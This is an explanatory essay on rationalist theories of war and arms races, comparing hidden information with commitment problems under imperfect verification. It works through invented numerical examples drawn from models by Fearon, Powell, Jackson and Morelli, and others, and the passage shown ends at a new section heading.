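# Do hidden information or commitment problems cause arms races and preventive war when verification is imperfect?

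## Why costly arming and war need explaining

An arms race is a competition in which rival states keep building weapons in response to each other. A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. States have tried to avoid both through arms control, which depends on verification, the use of satellites, spies, inspectors and declarations to check whether another state is keeping its word. Verification is rarely perfect, and scholars of international relations disagree about why that should matter. Some argue that states arm and fight because they know too little about each other. Others argue that states do so because they cannot commit themselves to a bargain, and that even full information would not prevent it.

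Both accounts address the same puzzle. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is hard to explain because it is costly. He set aside two familiar answers, that leaders are irrational and that leaders who order wars leave soldiers and citizens to bear the costs, and asked why rational leaders who count those costs would still fight. Even the winner would have done better to get the same settlement without a war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two governments did not agree beforehand on something like the outcome they expected, and so keep what the war destroyed. Neither the winner's net gain nor the lack of a world government to stop states from using force explains this.

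### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

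In Fearon's general version, the prize has size 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B. The range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. The balance of power affects where the range lies but not whether it exists. If A's chance of winning were 0.2, the range in the example would run from 10 to 30, and B would have no more reason to fight than before. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so *c* is high for two states with little to win from each other, even if a war between them would do modest damage.

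The result needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders must not like gambling for its own sake. Caution widens the range, since a cautious leader will take a sure 45 over a gamble worth 50 on average. A compulsive gambler would shrink it, but Fearon doubts that many heads of state have fit that description, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the sides must be able to divide the prize, or to make up for an indivisible one with money or concessions elsewhere. This is usually possible, because most disputes have many parts and states have bought and sold land for centuries. The usual counterexample is a throne, such as the Spanish one over which France and Prussia quarrelled before their war of 1870.

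### Arming poses the same puzzle

Weapons cost money, but they improve a state's odds in war and therefore the terms it can demand in peace. Suppose A can spend 5 on weapons that raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. The bargaining range then rises to 60–80. If the sides always settle in the middle, A's share rises from 60 to 70, or 65 after paying for the weapons, and B keeps 30. Both would do better if B gave A 67 on condition that A build nothing, because A would have 67 instead of 65 and B would have 33 instead of 30. A race in which both sides spend 5 and the odds stay at 0.6 is worse still, because the settlement is the same as before and the two sides have spent 10 between them.

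Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arming even more puzzling than war, because wars are rare and arming is everywhere. They put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, though they grant that some of it still benefits civilians.

Instability can therefore mean either costly arming that no deal restrains or an attack launched to stop a rival's arming. Coe and Vaynman's model treats both as a single "costly action", which can be anything from an invasion to counter-arming. That suits their purpose, but war can also replace an arms race. In Fearon's later draft, *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), two evenly matched states either build arms until neither could win by suddenly building more, or fight at the outset because the build-up would cost more than it is worth.

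### Two explanations

If a range of better settlements exists, something must keep the states out of it. Fearon found only two candidates that he thought convincing.

One explanation is hidden information. Suppose A does not know whether B would lose 10 or 30 by fighting. If A demands 80 of the prize, a B that would lose 30 gives in, because war is worth only 10 to it, while a B that would lose 10 fights, because war is worth 30 to it. A may think the gamble worth taking. B could tell A how much it would lose, and both would gain from avoiding the fight. But B has an incentive to claim the lower figure whether or not it is true, and A knows this. The explanation therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it.

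The other possible cause is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some agreement to fighting, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. This can happen even when the sides know everything about each other. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year, which will move the bargaining range to 80–100. A can promise today to stay content with 60, but both sides can see that A will have no reason to keep the promise. B may then attack now, while it still has a 40% chance of winning. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not expect A to invade. Whether that fear is enough to cause war depends on how large and fast the shift is compared with the costs of fighting, and Powell later worked out a general condition for this. Besides a coming shift in power, Fearon describes two other situations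 that create commitment problems: a large advantage to whoever strikes first, and a dispute over territory that itself makes its owner stronger.

The indivisible throne is also a commitment problem. A and B could draw lots for it, with a 60% chance for A. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war, so both should prefer it. But the loser would get nothing and could still fight for the throne, so the lottery works only if both can commit to accepting the result. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation for war.

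### What a rival is and what it has done

"Incomplete information" often refers to two different kinds of ignorance. A side may not know fixed facts about its rival, such as how good the rival's army is, how much it would suffer to win, or whether it wants conquest or only safety. Game theorists call such a fact the rival's type, and strictly, only ignorance of a type is incomplete information. A side may also not know what its rival has done, in particular whether it has started to arm. Textbooks call ignorance of such a hidden action imperfect information. The plain term for this case is hidden arming.

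States can know each other's types and still be limited in what they observe of each other's arming. In Fearon's 2011 model, each state knows the other's type completely but can build some weapons before its rival reacts. The more it can build in that time, the higher the level of arms at which the race stops. Coe and Vaynman point out that this delay amounts to a limit on what states can observe, even in models that formally treat arming as visible. "Complete information" in such models means that states know each other's types, though readers might easily take it to mean that nothing is hidden.

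The remedies differ as well. A state chooses whether to arm, so a rival can deter it by making arming too risky, which depends partly on the chance of being caught. Deterrence can't change the fact that a state already has a strong army. Whether a state is arming is also easier to prove, at least in principle. A government can open its factories to inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman note, but inspectors can't observe how long it would be willing to fight.

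The distinction between hidden actions and hidden facts blurs with time. A secret weapons programme is a hidden action while it runs, but if it succeeds and stays secret, the new weapon becomes a hidden fact about the state's strength. Coe and Vaynman keep the two apart by assuming that success becomes known at once. They reason that a newly armed state wants its rival to know, so that it can ask for more. That seems right for a weapon used mainly to extract concessions, but less obviously right for one that works best as a surprise.

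### Where shifts in power come from

Commitment problems like B's above require a shift in power, and it matters who, if anyone, chooses that shift. Nobody in the dispute chooses an exogenous shift. The standard example is a shift caused by faster economic growth on one side. An endogenous shift results from a state's own decision to invest in arms. Debs and Monteiro (2014) hold in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous, and *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, on Monteiro's website, calls exogenous shifts of that size rare.

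A state that sees its rival decide to arm can threaten to attack, and the threat may stop the arming before it starts. This is the idea behind Debs and Monteiro's theorem that peace prevails when the decision to arm is perfectly visible. Economic growth is different, because threats cannot deter it and closer monitoring does not slow it.

Shifts in power often have both exogenous and chosen causes. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, which came partly from Russia's size and economy and partly from how much its government chose to spend. A rising state also has choices when the shift is exogenous. Fearon observes that it may do well to give away some of its new strength if that prevents an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this.

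### Verification in three numbers

Three quantities describe how well one state can observe another's arming. The detection probability is the chance that, if a state arms, monitors notice it in a given period. The false-alarm probability is the chance that monitors report arming in a period when there was none. The delay is the time between the start of arming and the other side learning of it. Verification is imperfect if the detection probability is below 1, the false-alarm probability is above 0, or the delay is long enough to matter.

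Some invented figures show how the chance of detection and the time needed to build a weapon interact. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret programme. On average they notice it in the fifth month, but about a quarter of such programmes (0.8 to the sixth power) go unnoticed for six months. If the weapon takes a year to build, detection in the fifth month leaves seven months to respond. If it takes four months, detection in the fifth month comes too late.

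Suppose the monitors also have a false-alarm rate of 2% a month, and that before this month's report the watching state thought there was a 5% chance that its rival was arming. The chance of a true alarm this month is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so roughly two alarms in three are false. A state that attacks on such an alarm will more often than not fight a mistaken preventive war, meaning one against a state that was not arming. A month without an alarm lowers the suspicion only from 5% to about 4%. A state that complies fully for five years still has a 70% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

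Monitors can usually raise the probability of detection by sounding the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model. They say a modest rate would not change their results qualitatively, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

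### A test for what drives instability

A factor drives instability if states would stop arming or attacking without it. We can test for this by starting with a case in which states arm or fight. First, we remove the uncertainty, so that each side knows the other's type and sees at once whether it is arming, and check whether the states still arm or fight. Then we restore the uncertainty, let the states make binding commitments, and check again.

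If full information would prevent costly arming or war but binding agreements would not, the cause is hidden information. If binding agreements would prevent it but full information would not, the cause is a commitment problem. If either remedy would work alone, the conflict requires both problems, so it makes no sense to ask which is the real cause, although one may be much easier to remove. If neither remedy would work alone, then either each problem is enough to cause the conflict by itself or something else is causing it, such as a leader who likes taking risks.

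Fearon argues that hidden information and commitment problems are distinct mechanisms, but he expects them to work together. He thinks fear of Russia's growing power probably did not cause the war in 1914 by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk war, and they also misjudged that risk.

In this test, the power to bind means that states can hold themselves to a deal once they have made it. It does not oblige them to accept a deal, so a state that demands 80 from an opponent it has misjudged can still end up at war. It also matters which promises become binding, because a promise not to arm that held even when nobody was looking would eliminate hidden arming along with the commitment problem. Removing uncertainty can also do harm. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, an article on sudden shifts in power, reports that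 uncertainty about how power will change can itself promote peace, and that models which ignore this predict too many wars. At the first step, one therefore has to check whether removing uncertainty causes new conflict, as well as whether the old conflict remains.

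## War and arming when nothing is hidden

If a commitment problem can cause war by itself, it should do so even between states that know everything about each other. Powell therefore studied models with complete information. He complained that most earlier models could not produce such a war because they included the assumption that fully informed states would settle.

### When a shift in power is too large to bargain over

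Suppose a rising state and a declining state share the income of a province that yields 1 every year forever. Each state values income a year from now at 90% of the same income today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Either state can start a war in any year. The winner takes the whole stream, but war destroys 10% of it, leaving 9. The rising state would win a war this year with probability 0.3, so war now is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to the rising state and 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 to the declining one. The structure of this example is Powell's, but the figures are invented.

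Both sides would do better to split the income 68 to 32 every year than to fight. That split is worth 6.8 to the declining state and 3.2 to the rising one. But suppose both know that the rising state's chance of winning will increase to 0.6 next year and stay there. From then on it can secure 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 by fighting, so it will break any agreement that leaves it with 3.2. The most it can credibly offer is all of this year's income, worth 1, plus the 4.6 left from later income after it takes its 5.4. That 4.6 is worth 4.14 today. The declining state can therefore get at most 5.14 by waiting and 6.3 by fighting, so it fights.

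If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 0.4, it can secure just 3.6 next year. That leaves 6.4 for the declining state, worth 5.76 today. The declining state can get up to 6.76 by waiting, so it has no reason to fight.

The general condition follows from the same steps. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream and *δ* the discount factor, the weight a state gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Let *D* be what the declining state can secure by fighting now, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ what the rising state can secure by fighting now and next year. The declining state fights if

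*D* > 1 + *δ*(*B* − *R*₁).

The stream consists of this year's 1 and an identical stream that starts next year, so *B* = 1 + *δB*, and the right-hand side equals *B* − *δR*₁. Rearranging and subtracting *R*₀ from both sides gives Powell's condition:

*δR*₁ − *R*₀ > *B* − (*R*₀ + *D*).

The left-hand side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states save by not fighting. In the example the surplus is 1, so the larger shift (0.9 × 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.16) exceeds it and the smaller shift (0.9 × 3.6 − 2.7 = 0.54) does not.

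With these figures, the dividing line is a rise of about 16 percentage points. It would fall to about 11 points if the states cared about the future almost as much as about the present, so patience makes war more likely here. More destructive wars raise the line, and if war destroyed half the prize, no shift in power would be large enough to meet the condition.

The condition guarantees war, but war can also happen without it. Suppose the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 takes three years, in equal steps. No single step meets the condition. But even if the declining state took all the income for those three years, and as much as it could get afterwards, its total would be only 6.06, so it would fight at the outset. If the rise took four years, it could get up to 6.46 and would wait. Whether war happens depends on how much power shifts before the declining state has collected enough to make up for its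 later weakness. The shift in this model is exogenous, so threats cannot deter it as they might deter a decision to arm.

### First strikes, strategic ground and thrones

A coming shift in power is one of the three commitment problems Fearon described. Another is a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose two equal states would each win with probability 0.6 if they attacked first and 0.4 if they were attacked, and war destroys 10% of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 54% of the prize, to each state, and no split gives both that much. If the attacker's chance of winning were only 0.55, attacking would be worth 49.5%, and both would prefer an even split to attacking.

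Both states would do better with an even split of the prize than with a war in which each is equally likely to strike first, because such a war is worth only 45% of the prize to each. They fight because neither can commit to holding its fire. Powell interprets this as another shift in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. War follows if this drop, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the share that war destroys.

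Fearon's remaining case is a dispute over something that makes its owner stronger, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. In an unpublished 1996 paper, which Powell discusses, Fearon found that a state can lose one piece of land after another without a war, even though each concession makes the next harder to refuse. This happens if each piece changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, because the stronger state can then demand the most its rival would give up each time rather than fight.

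War comes when control of a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river line, abruptly changes the odds of winning. In Fearon's model, any jump in the odds could be enough if the states were patient, partly because he gave war a fixed cost, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of income. In Powell's model, war instead destroys a fixed share of the prize. The size of the jump then matters if the state that gives ground also makes the offers. If war destroys 10% of the prize, the odds must jump by about 11 percentage points before that state will fight. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, any jump can still lead to war. The two cases differ because the side making the offers keeps what war would have destroyed, which helps offset a loss of power.

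Fearon's three cases therefore share a mechanism. A state that is strong now expects to become weaker, and its rival can't credibly promise it more than the rival will later be willing to give. The loss of power can come from economic growth, the decision to keep negotiating, or the settlement itself. Powell thought it important to identify such a mechanism because no state can bind itself under anarchy, so without one, "commitment problem" could describe every war.

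Powell finds a related problem inside states. Suppose a state would win a war with probability 0.6, and war destroys 10% of the prize. The governing faction keeps 80% of whatever the state gets and must give the other faction 20%. It has a 50% chance of staying in power if it settles, but an 80% chance if it fights and wins. The faction would then prefer peace only if a settlement gave the state about 73% of the prize, but the other state would concede at most 64%. If the state were a single actor, 54% would be enough. Both factions would gain from peace if the opposition could commit to sharing more after taking office, but it can't.

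Powell considers indivisible stakes a fourth commitment problem, though one that requires no shift in power. The argument for drawing lots over a throne works for any prize. It also works for leaders who like to gamble, because drawing lots would give them the same gamble as war with smaller losses. Fearon's assumption that leaders do not like gambling is therefore unnecessary.

### When staying armed costs more than war

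In the models above, weapons cost nothing. Powell shows that when states have to pay for them, war can make sense even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose two states together spend 12% of their resources each year deterring each other, while a war would permanently destroy 10% but let the winner disarm. If both states care enough about the future, at least one would rather fight than keep spending on deterrence. Powell also counts the advantage a state gains by arming for an attack while its rival stays at its usual level of arms, so war can be tempting even when the military burden is somewhat smaller than the destruction.

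President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it would suffer itself. He feared that paying for this indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into dictatorship, and that the government might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell points out that Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about what it would cost. The letter shows that a leader made this comparison, but not that the comparison has caused a war, since the United States never launched the one he described.

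Victory can also bring a lasting advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that states have good reasons to settle if they consider only the present, but that war brings compounding rewards when doing better than a rival today means doing better tomorrow. To keep the peace, each side must then give up the chance of a permanent lead.

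Whether war is better than peace can depend on how many years states consider, as in this invented example. Two equal states divide 100 a year, and each spends 10 on arms, so peace gives each of them 40. A war would destroy half of this year's 100, and the winner would get everything from next year on without needing any weapons. Each side can expect 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 in the year of the war, which is 25 less than under peace, and 50 in every later year, which is 10 more. Peace is better over three years, by 120 to 115, but war is better over four, by 165 to 160. A longer future makes war more attractive here because a war can end the dealings between the two states, although repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate by giving each more to lose from cheating.

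These states would not fight if they could commit to disarming. Each would then get 50 a year in peace, as much as it could expect from the years after a war, and nothing would be destroyed. The question is why they can't reach or keep such an agreement.

### Why disarmament can fail

Fearon's 2011 draft gives one answer, which he calls "break out." A state that suddenly builds more weapons may gain enough of a lead to attack. In the simplest version of his model, each state decides every year whether to build one weapon, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. The states stop building at the first level where one extra weapon would not be enough to win, which is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

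If an attacker needs *m* = 3 times as many weapons as the defender, the race stops at one weapon each, because a second would give only a two-to-one advantage. It stops at two each when *m* = 2, three each when *m* = 1.5, and eleven each when *m* = 1.1. As *m* approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit.

The same arithmetic limits disarmament. Suppose *m* is 1.5 and both states agree to go from three weapons to two. A state that then built one more would have three against two, exactly the ratio it needs to win. Both know this, so the agreement would not hold even though neither is hiding its aims. Defences that make attack harder would let the states disarm further.

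Arming and war are harder to predict when one state wants conquest and the other wants only security, even if both know which is which. The state that wants security should build weapons if the aggressor will, but the aggressor has no reason to pay for weapons that its rival will match. If the aggressor does not build, its rival need not build either, which gives the aggressor a reason to build. In Fearon's solution, each state builds with some probability, and war or extortion follows if the aggressor builds in a year when its rival does not. He doubts that this would make war very likely.

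Fearon returned to arming in a 2018 article. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) describes it as combining two reasons to arm: deterring an attack and gaining leverage in negotiations. Fearon finds that states can remain armed and at peace without randomising when they disagree about other issues as well as about who owns what.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos ask when states can go without arms. About 26 of the world's 196 countries have no army, though treaties with a protector explain seven of these. In their model, each state decides how much to arm and whether to declare war in a single move. This makes an unarmed state a tempting target, because its rival can arm and attack before the unarmed state can respond. Unarmed peace can last only if war is destructive, enough of each side's output is safe from seizure, and the two sides have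 similar resources. The poorer side is usually more tempted to attack, so a gift from the richer side can sometimes preserve the peace, even if the poorer side promises nothing in return.

### Hawks, doves and deterrents

In Fearon's model, where weapons last, break-out sets a minimum level of arms. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2007) studies forces that states must pay for again each year, such as soldiers. Both states choose their force levels at the same time, then see each other's level and decide whether to fight.

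The outcome depends on what war costs. In one of their examples, each state produces, say, 100 a year and values next year's output half as much as this year's. Its chance of winning a war equals its share of all arms. The winner takes half of the loser's future output, and the rest is lost. If war costs each side more than 50, they can live in peace without arms. If it costs less than 12.5, each spends 37.5 on arms and they fight at once, since war is cheaper than paying for arms year after year.

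Between those costs, no single level of arms is stable. If both states were heavily armed, neither would want to attack, so either could save money by arming slightly less. If both were lightly armed, one could gain by arming heavily and attacking. Lasting peace at a fixed level is possible only by coincidence, when war and peace are worth exactly the same. Otherwise the states must vary their arms unpredictably, and war breaks out sooner or later. The unpredictable variation can also be interpreted as differences among many countries, each with its own steady policy.

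Jackson and Morelli show that three kinds of arms level must then exist. Doves arm lightly and never attack, but are sometimes attacked. Hawks arm heavily and attack doves. Deterrents arm enough to discourage hawks, but would have done better with fewer arms if they had known their rival was a dove.

Deterrents are necessary because in a world of only hawks and doves, every state would become a hawk. If being a hawk is at least as good as being a dove when the rival is a dove, it must be even better when the rival is a hawk, because it improves the odds by as much and also avoids a war. Deterrents prevent this shift by giving hawks fewer victims.

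In a simpler version of the model with only three levels of arms, war becomes less likely if heavy arms become more effective against light ones, because more states choose to be deterrents. States may still be worse off, since they may spend more on arms.

Jackson and Morelli also let the states make binding settlements with some probability after they have armed. A dove can then pay a hawk not to attack. As settlements become more likely, war becomes rarer, but hawks become more common, and disputes without a settlement more often end in war. Up to a point, the states' expected welfare does not change, because the extra arming cancels out the gains from peace. A commitment not to fight therefore does not replace a commitment not to arm. Jackson and Morelli report that wars and arms levels between 1816 and 2000 fit these predictions, though much else about war and diplomacy changed over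 that time.

### What complete information leaves out

Models with complete information about strength and aims differ in what a state knows about its rival's arming. In Powell's model of shifting power, nothing is hidden. The declining state knows when and by how much it will decline, so it would learn nothing new from better monitoring, and war results purely from a commitment problem.

In the models of break-out, arming is briefly hidden because each state chooses its arms without seeing what its rival is building. In Fearon's model and in Jackson and Morelli's, states learn what the other has built before they decide whether to attack. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, states choose arms and war at the same time, so they must decide whether to attack without knowing what the other has built.

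The order of moves can decide whether there is war. Jackson and Morelli contrast their model with one that Powell published in 1993, in which states take turns setting their forces. Each state knows that its rival will see its forces and can respond before the state can change them again. Making arms visible in time prevents attacks in that model, so peace is permanent, but states must still spend on weapons to deter each other. In Fearon's model, how quickly a state can build in response matters as much as monitoring, since seeing a rival's new weapons is of little use to a state that can't match them before an attack.

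## Hidden strength and hidden intentions

In Powell's model of shifting power, both states know what a war would be worth to each of them. Suppose instead that A must offer B a share of a prize worth 1 without knowing how strong B's army is. B would win a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and A considers the two equally likely. War destroys 10% of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to a weak B and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to a strong one.

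If A offers 0.63, B accepts whatever its strength, and A keeps 0.37. If A offers 0.36, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.64, but a strong B fights and A expects 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The low offer gives A 0.455 on average, which is more than 0.37, so A makes it even though it leads to war half the time. Powell describes this as a risk–return trade-off. A larger offer makes war less likely, but it gives a weak rival more than it would have settled for.

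If A knew B's strength, it would offer 0.36 to a weak B and 0.63 to a strong one, avoid war and keep 0.505 on average. Not knowing therefore lowers A's average share by 0.05, which is the 50% chance of war times the 0.1 that war destroys. A would make the safe offer if it thought the chance of a strong B was above about 73%, or if war destroyed more than about 23% of the prize.

B can't prevent the war just by saying it is strong, because a weak B would have the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon described. It would get 0.63 instead of 0.36 if A believed it was strong. B could display its forces, but that might teach A how to defeat them. In this example, a strong B also has little to gain from proving its strength, because A would offer it only the 0.63 it already expects from war.

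B may not know its own strength either. States can spend resources to learn theirs through secret exercises and weapons tests, and *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) studies when they will. In the example, an uninformed B values war at 0.495, the average of 0.36 and 0.63, so it would accept an offer of 0.495 rather than fight. But an offer that B is only just willing to accept also gives it the strongest reason to investigate. B has an even chance of finding that it is strong, in which case it gains 0.135 by fighting instead of accepting, so learning is worth about 0.07.

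If learning costs less than that, A can't be sure whether B has learned its own strength. An offer of 0.36 leads to war half the time if B knows its strength, but it always leads to war if B doesn't, because an uninformed B expects 0.495 from fighting. Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when learning is moderately costly, partly because A sometimes makes this low offer to an uninformed B. When learning is very costly, no one learns and there is no war.

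### Fear of a rival's aims

A state may also be unsure what its rival wants. Weapons bought for defence can usually be used for attack, so a state that arms to feel safe may frighten its neighbours into arming too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and they call the resulting build-up of fear and weapons a spiral. Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea in the 1970s, thought spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand them.

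Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that suspicion between states can grow without their leaders making any mistake. In his model some states are greedy and others want only security, and no state knows which kind its rival is. Suppose that 10% of states are greedy, that greedy states always arm, and that security seekers arm half the time. A state that sees its rival arm should raise its estimate that the rival is greedy from 10% to 18%. Arming is evidence of greed even though most states that arm want only security. Kydd also asked when security seekers can reassure a rival by holding back. In this example, restraint would prove that a state wants only security, because greedy states always arm.

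How much suspicion a state can tolerate before it arms depends on what it risks by trusting its rival. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) sets out a simple version of the dilemma. As an example with invented payoffs, suppose a security seeker gets 1 if neither side arms, 0.5 if it alone arms, 0 if both arm, and −2 if only its rival arms. It should stay unarmed only if it thinks its rival has less than a 20% chance of arming. If more than 20% of states are greedy, all states arm, including pairs of security seekers that would both have preferred not to. If 5% are greedy, security seekers can trust each other.

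Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that even very small doubts about whether a rival will arm can cause an arms race if states differ by degrees in how readily they arm. Suppose that 5% of states always arm. Another 10% arm if they see a 5% chance that their rival will, which brings the total to 15%. Another 20% arm at a 15% chance, which brings it to 35%. If 30% more arm at a 35% chance and the rest at 65%, every state arms, although 95% of them would have preferred that no state arm.

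The process continues only if there are enough nervous states at each step. If 15% of states armed but the other 85% would arm only at a risk of at least 20%, the arming could stop at 15%. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an arms race is therefore certain only when states are sufficiently unsure how strongly their rivals feel about arming. Kydd's model has only two kinds of state, so a few greedy ones do not set off this chain.

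Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can prevent an arms race, even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and can call itself a dove without penalty. Talk can work because states can have reason to send different messages. Very tough states, which will arm in any case, and peaceful states both call themselves doves, mainly to keep their rival from arming. Fairly tough states want above all to match what their rival does. They call themselves hawks, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what the rival will do. Because fairly tough states don't call themselves doves, a dovish message is reassuring enough for peaceful states to stay unarmed. If states that always arm are rare enough, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

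The historical record is less encouraging. Baliga and Sjöström point out that Winston Churchill proposed to Germany a one-year pause in warship building for 1913, but Germany's hawkish response set off a race. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep. In their model, too, a very tough state pretends to be a dove, so talks work only if such states are rare. They think the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 treaty banning some nuclear tests.

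These models assume that the two sides would be content if neither armed. In Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control*, the states have a real conflict of interest, and the hidden information is whether one of them can bear the strain of more military spending. Reassurance about aims is then of little use. Kydd's results support the common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most.

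Baliga and Sjöström also warn that talking about intentions can't help when the problem is a faulty warning system. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this problem misperception, to distinguish it from mistrust of a rival's aims. Suppose that 10% of states are greedy, and that one state decides whether to arm after observing another but mistakes restraint for arming 5% of the time. With the payoffs above, a security seeker that thinks it has seen arming will also arm. About 4% of encounters then end in a conflict between two security seekers, and 19% end in a conflict involving at least one greedy state. These tragic conflicts between security seekers become rarer as mistakes become rarer. Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that they are probably a small share of the conflicts we observe.

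Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a different conclusion for states that deal with each other repeatedly. If Sparta wrongly believes that Athens is arming, it arms in response. Athens doesn't know about the mistake, so it sees an unprovoked build-up and arms too. They call this a misunderstanding, since each side is wrong about what the other has seen. One mistake can start a long or even permanent conflict, and such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misperception approaches zero. An error with a 1% chance of happening in any year has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in fifty years.

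### Secrets that states create

The states discussed so far started with secrets about their strength or aims, but states can also create such secrets on purpose. Suppose that an attacker would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 40 by attacking an armed one. It will hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its target is armed. A state that arms a third of the time can therefore deter attack as well as one that always arms, at a third of the average cost, provided that nobody can tell whether it has armed. This ambiguity can replace some weapons but not all, because an attacker would attack a state that it expected never to arm.

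In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Meirowitz and Sartori model two states that start with no private information. The states invest in their armies, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. In a large class of such models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

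In Jackson and Morelli's model of hawks and doves, predictable arming would not last. If both states were sure to arm and stay at peace, one could secretly save money by not arming, and if neither armed, one could secretly arm and dominate its rival. Each state therefore arms with some probability, and neither knows the other's strength when they bargain.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar model to study whether peace talks help. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each can arm secretly at a cost of 0.09. Each state then names the share it wants, and they fight if the demands add up to more than the prize. War destroys 20% of the prize. An armed state beats an unarmed one with probability 0.8, and equally armed states have even odds.

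An armed state demands 0.64, because it could expect that much by fighting an unarmed rival. An unarmed state settles for 0.36 against an armed rival and for half against an unarmed one. War happens only if both states are armed. In the best equilibrium, each state arms with 50% probability, so the chance of war is 25%. Armed and unarmed states then both expect 0.43 after the cost of weapons, so neither has a reason to change.

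Suppose the two sides meet before making demands and tell each other how strong they are, and that these talks settle one in eleven of the disputes in which both are armed. If states armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall to about 23%. But arming is now less dangerous, while an unarmed state still gets only 0.36 from an armed rival. States therefore arm more often, until the greater risk of meeting another armed state cancels out the advantage of arming. The chance of war ends up at 27.5%, higher than without talks.

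A mediator can do better by hearing each side in private. When one state is armed and the other isn't, the mediator sometimes proposes an even split. The armed state accepts because its rival might be armed too, in which case fighting would be worth only 0.4. Unarmed states get a better deal on average, so states have less reason to arm. To stop unarmed states from claiming to be armed, the mediator must sometimes walk away when both sides say they are armed, even though this leads to war.

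| | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war | Average value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 0.430 |
| Direct talks | 55% | 27.5% | 0.423 |
| Best mediation | 44% | 17% | 0.443 |

The mediator in this model has no inside information, can't enforce a settlement, and tries only to settle the current dispute, yet it reduces arming as much as a mediator trying to do so could. Meirowitz and colleagues show that direct talks backfire when arming is moderately expensive, and mediation works only if the sides are unlikely to reopen negotiations after the mediator leaves. In a related paper, Meirowitz and Morelli report that outside efforts to make war less destructive can make conflict more likely if they apply to everyone alike.

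Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether spying or inspections would reduce arming. In the example, if spying or inspections showed each side the other's strength just before they bargained, war would end but arming would increase. Two armed states would split the prize evenly, and an unarmed state would give an armed one at least 0.64. Weapons would therefore add at least 0.14 to a state's share whatever its rival did, and they would cost 0.09. Both states would arm and end up with 0.41 each, less than in any row of the table. With a binding agreement not to arm, each would get 0.5.

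### Wars that outlast ignorance

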